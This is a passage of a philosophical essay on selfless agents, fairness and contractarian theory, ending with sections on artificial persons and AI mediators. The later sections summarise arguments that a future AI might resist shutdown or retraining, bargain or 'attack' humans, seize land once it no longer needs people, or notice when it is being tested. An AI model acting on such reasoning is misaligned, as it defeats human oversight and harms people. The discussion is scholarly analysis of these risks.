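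Terry and Hill's wife also differ from Dora in that they had interests, which they neglected. Terry's body needed rest whether or not she thought she should have it, and Hill's wife had friends to lose. A critic can therefore say that they were mistaken about themselves. An agent with no needs isn't mistaken when it says that it doesn't mind whether it washes up. Anyone who still calls it servile has to believe that it has a worth that doesn't depend on its interests, and then has to explain how Ben should respect that worth. He could perhaps ask Dora for things instead of ordering her about, and refrain from lying to her, but it is much less clear that he should do half the cleaning.

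*Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), a University of Michigan dissertation, argues that extreme deference weakens a person's disposition to hold herself answerable to others, which people need if they are to deliberate together and share their aims. This objection doesn't depend on neglected needs. If Dora wanted only what Ben wanted, he would gain nothing by asking her advice, since she would repeat his own opinion. But the Dora who wants him to be healthy doesn't defer to him, even though she wants nothing for herself. She argues with him about cigarettes, and she can offer her own reasons and listen to his.

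### Saints with and without a self

*Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) asks whether anyone should want to be perfectly unselfish. It imagines people who are as morally good as possible and devote their lives to helping others. A Loving Saint does this gladly, because his happiness lies in theirs. A Rational Saint wants much the same things as the rest of us but gives them up out of duty. Either way, someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. He can't enjoy sarcasm, because it treats people's faults as hopeless, and he can't justify fine cooking when the same effort could help someone in need.

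Wolf argues that the desire to be morally perfect removes or demotes a person's other desires. A swimmer who trains for the Olympics also gives up a great deal, but only because her passion for swimming is stronger than her other desires. If the Loving Saint can cheerfully drop his fishing trip at a moment's notice, one suspects he never really loved fishing. Sainthood disturbs Wolf because it seems to require "either the lack or the denial of the existence of an identifiable, personal self".

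Of Wolf's two kinds of moral saint, only the Loving Saint comes close to being a selfless agent, since the Rational Saint has interests but sets them aside. In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) observes that most of Wolf's argument does not use this distinction. *Hip to Be Square* adds that if the distinction is justified, Wolf should have argued against each kind of saint separately.

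Wolf's saints are by definition as morally good as possible, and she concludes only that we have good reason not to want to be like them. If sainthood requires the lack of a personal self, then an agent without one can be morally perfect. So Wolf's argument, which people often cite against selflessness, supports the view that selfless agents can take part in morality.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like Wolf's. Francis of Assisi was eccentric, and Gandhi offended people by being "very, very truthful instead of very, very nice". Albert Schweitzer kept a piano in Africa and played it even before he realised the skill would help him raise money for his mission. Adams explains that saints don't try to make every action as good as possible. They believe God's goodness is more than enough for every need, so they don't feel they must meet every need themselves.

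This is a strong reply to the charge that saints are dull, but it barely applies to agents with no interests. Adams says that saints have typically been intensely interested in their own perfection and happiness, and would otherwise hardly have been fit to lead others towards them. They could give so freely because they trusted God to provide for them, whereas Dora has no interests to entrust to anyone. So Adams shows that great devotion to others is compatible with having a self, but leaves open whether it is possible without one.

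### What a selfless agent can do for others

Much of morality concerns other people, but the critics have mostly described what a selfless agent can't do for itself. Cottingham, in *Ethics of self concern*, describes a common view of children's moral development. On this view, children first learn that they are "nothing special" and that other children have an equal claim on their parents' and teachers' attention. Later they learn to extend to others the concern they feel for themselves. If that is moral progress, an agent without self-concern has much less to unlearn.

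Dora makes a poor example here because she cares only about Ben. A better one is Clara, a nurse who cares equally about everyone else and wants nothing for herself. She doesn't cheat or hurt people, and she helps whoever needs her most. But she might be tempted to break a promise to one patient because she could do slightly more good for another. To keep her promises reliably, she would have to understand that the first patient is entitled to hold her to her word. Self-interested people have to learn this too, though, and their interests often make it harder.

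Clara can also condemn wrongdoing, since the only reaction she lacks is resentment on her own behalf. Strawson describes indignation as "resentment on behalf of another, where one's own interest and dignity are not involved", and he thinks this impersonal character is partly what entitles us to call it moral. If a porter steals from a patient, Clara can be as angry as anyone. If she neglects a patient herself, she can feel guilty, which Strawson counts as a demand that people make on themselves for others' sake.

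Strawson doubts that human beings can have some of these feelings without the others. He says that if we can imagine someone with one or two of the three fully developed and no trace of the rest, we are imagining "a moral idiot or a saint". This doesn't settle which of the two Clara is. But a man who resents every slight to himself and never minds what happens to anyone else would be, in Strawson's terms, something like a moral solipsist, and most people would think he had missed far more of morality than Clara has.

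A personal stake disqualifies people from some roles. A judge may not hear a case about his own property, and the law in many countries forbids trustees to profit from their position. Suppose a girl inherits a house that is worth £200,000 to her if she keeps it, and a buyer would pay up to £300,000. If both care only about money, the Nash solution puts the price at £250,000. A greedy guardian might sell the house for £210,000 in return for a secret payment of £20,000. As guardian, Clara wouldn't do this, because she has no use for the money. Dora would be easy to corrupt, because the buyer would only have to offer Ben a job.

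So an agent can negotiate well without interests of its own. A contractarian can accept this, because the bargain is still about the interests of the girl and the buyer. On the contractarian view, the girl is the party to the bargain, and her guardian only speaks for her. But the guardian's case does rule out the stronger claim that an agent needs a personal stake to understand and argue about terms.

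A court would have some way to hold Clara to account. An ordinary guardian who cheats can lose her savings or her good name, and Clara wouldn't mind losing either for its own sake. But she wants the girl to do well, so she would mind if the court replaced her with someone worse. The court would have no such hold over Iris.

Clara might also misjudge what matters to people. If she would give away her own watch without a thought, she may not see why a patient is so upset at losing his. Adams's remarks on saints and happiness suggest that this could be a real handicap. She can ask the patient, and doctors learn to treat pains they have never felt. But she would depend heavily on what people told her, and some of her patients can't talk.

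### Which roles each theory allows

The theories disagree mainly about whether an agent like Clara can claim anything for herself.

| Theory | Claiming | Owing | Judging | Representing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's rational bargain | No, she wants no share | The bargain gives her no reason to comply | Yes | Yes |
| Harman's tacit convention | Whatever the group's terms give her | Yes, if she intends to keep to the terms | Yes | Yes |
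| Scanlon's mutual justification | Only if some principle could be bad for her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darwall's authority to make demands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Care ethics | Very little, since she needs no care | Yes | Yes, if she understands people's needs | Yes |
| Singer's utilitarianism | No, she has no interests to weigh | She ought to help, but owes it to nobody in particular | Yes | Yes |

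Darwall is the most generous to Clara because he ties claims to authority. She can demand that the man in his example get off her foot, even if it doesn't hurt and she has no plans to walk anywhere. That seems right about some intrusions, such as reading a colleague's letters without asking, which would be wrong even if she wouldn't have minded. But it is harder to say what Clara's complaint would be if the man stayed on her foot.

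She could still make some demands that look like claims for herself. She might insist on a lunch break, because tired nurses make mistakes. But if her patients were just as safe without it, she would have nothing to complain about, so she claims the break on their behalf.

Gauthier's theory has the most difficulty explaining how Clara could owe anything to others. Her benevolence may lead her to keep the agreed terms, but the bargain itself gives her no reason to, since she gains nothing from it. Her partners might not care why she complies, as long as they can rely on her. They would have reason to worry if she thought it kinder to give their rent money to a family in greater need. Harman's theory requires only that she intend to keep the group's terms, and she could form that intention for other people's sake.

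Iris can do much less. She could learn the rules and say correctly whether someone had broken them, but she would feel no indignation. She could owe people things in the sense that they had good reason to expect them of her. But unless reason alone can motivate her, nothing would make her meet those obligations or keep pressing someone else's claim when it became tiresome.

Clara can take part as fully as she does only because other people have interests. She can press the patient's complaint about his watch because he wants it back. If all her patients were like her, none of them would mind losing a watch, and she would have no complaints to press.

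## Beings that need nothing from others

Gyges, the shepherd with the ring of invisibility, did not have to fear punishment, but he still needed other people. He wanted to be king, and a king needs subjects who grow food, pay taxes and mostly obey the law. If everyone had owned such a ring, too few people might have done these things for the kingdom to be worth taking.

Aristotle says in the *Politics* that someone who is self-sufficient and so doesn't need the city must be either a beast or a god. If such a god has aims, it can achieve them without help, and nobody can punish it for how it does so.

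People can gain from an agreement by working together, or by no longer having to fear each other. Some agents can gain in only one of these ways, or in neither.

| | Others can punish it | Others can't punish it |
|---|---|---|
| It needs their cooperation | Ordinary people | Gyges with his ring |
| It doesn't need their cooperation | A hermit with a garden | Aristotle's god |

A hermit who never trades with anyone still has a reason to accept a rule against theft, because his neighbours could raid his garden. A god that nobody can harm has no such reason. This lack of a reason hardly matters if the god only wants to contemplate eternal truths, because nobody else's plans interfere with that.

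Suppose instead that a being called Thea likes looking at a lake and wants all 10 units of a river's water to fill it. A village downstream needs 4 units to survive. Nobody can stop Thea, so without an agreement she gets 10 and the village gets nothing. If she left the villagers 4, she would lose 4 and get nothing in return, so there is no cooperative surplus. The only division that doesn't leave her worse off gives her the whole river. If the villagers could sing her songs that she valued as much as 5 units of water, she would gain 1 by leaving them the 4 they need, but their survival would then depend on how much she liked the songs.

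Thea could easily follow a fair rule that leaves the villagers enough to drink. She understands the rule and has the self-control to keep to it, but she gains nothing by accepting it.

### What each theory can tell her

Gauthier's proviso would forbid Thea to take the villagers' water. But his defence of it works only for someone who needs willing partners, and Thea doesn't. Being known as a cheat wouldn't hurt her, because it would only exclude her from cooperation she doesn't want. Harman's theory doesn't apply to her either, unless she already intends to keep an agreement with the villagers. She is in the same position as his beings from outer space.

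Partner choice explains fairness in creatures whose ancestors needed partners. A human who became as powerful as Thea might stay fair, because a human conscience could outlast the need that produced it. But if Thea never needed anyone, partner choice can't explain any sense of fairness she has.

Scanlon's test gives a clear answer because it doesn't depend on what the villagers can do for Thea. She can't reasonably reject a principle that leaves them 4 units, since a smaller lake is a slight burden compared with dying of thirst. Thea can also make claims, which Clara, the selfless nurse, mostly couldn't. If the villagers wanted the rest of the river for ornamental fountains, Thea could object that they were ruining her lake for very little. But the test can't make her care whether she can justify herself to the villagers.

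Darwall's argument would have to start from a demand that Thea makes of others, but a being that can take what it wants may never need to make one.

Held's argument that everyone begins life as a dependent child doesn't apply to Thea, but care ethics still does, because its central example is a parent with a baby who can neither repay nor threaten anyone. If anything, the parent's greater power makes the duty stronger. Singer would tell Thea that thirst is bad for the villagers. Both answers give her a reason to leave them water that doesn't depend on her own advantage.

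### Artificial persons

Artificial agents might one day come close to Thea's position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, approach the possibility through Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which counts people as full members of society if they have two capacities. The first is a sense of justice, which lets a person understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Without it, she wouldn't recognise that other people's claims have any force of their own. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which lets her form, revise and pursue a view of what makes her life worthwhile. She would otherwise have no aims to advance by cooperating.

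This account is more favorable to Clara than most. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that an altruist who devotes himself to easing other people's suffering and doesn't care how his own life feels could still have a conception of the good. So Clara, who wants nothing for herself, could be a full member of society, because she has ends that others can help or hinder.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no feelings at all could in principle have both capacities. It is hardest to show that such a system could act *from* principles of justice, and not merely in accordance with them. For Rawls, the people who fail this test are those who comply only while it suits them. They infer from this that the commitment must hold when circumstances change, whatever the agent feels. Researchers could test this by simulating votes with the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in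 the minority, and checking whether it applies the same principles in both positions.

That is rather like lending someone the ring of Gyges and watching what he does. Gyges showed what he was like because he was sure that nobody could see him, but the two philosophers acknowledge that a sophisticated system may realise it is being tested.

A critic could also object that nothing can go well or badly for a system without feelings, any more than for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that people can reasonably hold theories of welfare on which knowledge or achievement is good for someone whether or not it feels good. They add that a liberal state shouldn't base anyone's standing on one disputed theory. This is a good argument against letting the state settle the question, but it doesn't show that things can go well or badly for the system.

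They don't think any current system has the two capacities. Language models can reason well about moral questions but behave too inconsistently. The idea that one could pursue a conception of the good over a whole life is "presently fanciful". They expect a system to acquire these capacities only if its designers deliberately build them in.

An AI system might not fit Rawls's circumstances of justice, which include rough equality of power and moderate scarcity. It could copy itself, merge the copies, restore itself from a backup and survive indefinitely. It would need computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the circumstances of justice explain both why cooperation is possible and why it is necessary. They ask whether artificial persons, like Aristotle's gods, might not need a political community.

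These features don't all make a system more independent. A backup makes an attack less dangerous, and indefinite survival could help in a negotiation, since a party that can wait for decades has less reason to accept an equal split. But if one copy uses a kilowatt, a million copies use a gigawatt, so a system that multiplies at will could run very short of energy. Somebody also has to build the power stations and replace the worn-out chips. As long as people do that work, the system depends on them much as Gyges depended on his farmers.

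Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would still have valid claims even if the circumstances of justice disappeared, though not the same claims as human beings. "One person, one vote" makes little sense for someone who can copy himself before an election. They borrow the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that principles that depend on facts rest on deeper principles that don't. If he is right, people could keep their basic commitment to fairness and equality and work out new rules for the new facts. Contractarians can't accept this so easily, because they think the circumstances of justice give people their reason to accept any rules at all.

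### A mediator with no stake

An artificial agent could also help people reach an agreement without being a party to it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system whose decisions affect several people should work out what those people would agree to. In the paper's example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has accepted an invitation and is happy for it to go on late. A police officer who knows only the rule will stop the party, but a system that knows everyone has consented and understands the rule's purpose would make an exception.

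The system has to decide how much effort to spend on each case. In one version of the proposal, it chooses the method of reasoning with the highest expected score, where

score = product of the affected parties' gains − cost of using the method.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. A mediator with no stake has to be left out of that product, because its gain of zero would make the product zero for every agreement, as the indifferent Iris's gain did.

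Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it is out of reach. In the easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain gave the same answer. In the hard ones, everyone would gain if the system broke the rule. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right, but wrote the longest answers. When the models could choose between the two methods, they usually used the longer reasoning only for the hard cases.

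The researchers had decided which answers were right by working out what the parties would agree to in a bargain. The results therefore show that the models can follow this method, but not that the method gives morally correct answers.

Having no stake removes one source of bias, as it did for Clara when she acted as a guardian. But a mediator must understand the people involved to notice when the terms hurt them, which they would notice for themselves. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may understand our point of view better than we could understand its. Even so, knowing what people are generally like doesn't tell it whether this colleague would mind having her file opened. Levine and colleagues therefore want people to do the bargaining themselves in some new situations that affect many parties.

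A neutral mediator may also reproduce an unfair balance of power. Suppose the well owner and the herder ask such a system to set the price of her water. The proposal excludes agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, but she has used none of these. If the system maximises the product of their gains, the herder's desperation will raise the price to a level that leaves his family hungry, even though the system favours neither of them.

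Commentators on the related theory of human judgement have raised similar concerns. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that explaining how people judge unequal dealings requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Gabriel and Franklin, who also helped write the 2025 proposal, suggest a modified version in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* It centres on impartial deliberation, both for choosing the principles AI systems should follow and for guiding their moral reasoning. An impartial deliberator could presumably refuse to let the herder's desperation raise the price, but to do so it would need some idea of fairness before it worked out what the parties would agree to.

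A mediator could get that idea from Scanlon. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a home assistant that constructs each person's objections to an action and compares them one by one, regardless of how many there are on each side. This method could protect the herder, as Scanlon's own test did. However, the assistant counts an objection only if the action affects something the person herself values strongly enough. If a woman has learned to think little of her own interests, the assistant might find no objection to leaving her all the housework.

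### Trading with a rival

Other scholars would let artificial agents make agreements for themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals that people don't want. They point out that under current law such a system would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist, since either would prevent it from achieving its goals.

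They represent this conflict as a game. For people, attacking means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

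The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their exact values, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, the other could no longer sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably help either. The more generous the right, the more people would lose by honoring it, so the AI would expect them to revoke it.

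They propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make ordinary contracts and sue. Suppose a buyer and a seller each end up with 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. Without a court, someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, both end up with 2 after legal costs. Each then does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does. An AI could, for example, sell a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power, and both sides would gain from many such trades.

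The hope is that trade will eventually be worth more than victory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of peace gives each side 100, while attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 at once but ends the trade. Peace is then worth more after twenty years. But if people value each year's trade at only 90% of the previous year's, all future trade is worth 1,000 to them, and they would do better to attack. At 99%, it is worth 10,000, which is more than they would gain by attacking. An agent that expects to survive indefinitely may discount future trade less than people do, and so have more reason to keep the peace.

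In this example, trade can make peace stable without making it certain. If the AI expects people to attack anyway, it still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that contract rights would not solve every problem.

### When one side no longer needs the other

This argument requires each side to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein limit it to AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without bargaining, while much stronger ones "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking. Those stronger systems would be in Thea's position. Salib and Goldstein mention cleaner fish as an example of peace between unequal parties, but these fish are safe in a predator's mouth only because they are useful to it.

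They think people could remain useful for a long time because of comparative advantage, even to systems that do everything better. Suppose an AI can earn 1,000 units an hour designing medicines, and that cleaning its machines would take the AI one hour but would take a person five. The AI gains if it pays the person anything less than 1,000 units to do the cleaning and spends the hour it saves designing medicines.

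The AI's ability to copy itself weakens this argument. If it can run another copy for 30 units an hour, it will pay the cleaner at most 30 for his five hours, or 6 an hour, which may not be enough to live on. The argument from comparative advantage also applies only if the AI has to respect his property. If his labour is worth 30 to the AI, but the land that feeds him would be worth 80 as a site for solar panels, the AI gains more by taking the land. A law against theft would stop the AI only while someone could enforce it or the AI still had a reason to obey.

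The proposal requires AI systems only to respond to incentives, not to care about fairness, so it is useful for dealing with systems whose goals people can't control. But Rawls would call the result a *modus vivendi*, a peace that each side keeps only as long as it benefits. If an AI later stopped needing people, it would keep its old agreements only if it had some other motive, such as a sense of justice. Its makers would have had to build in that motive while it still needed them.
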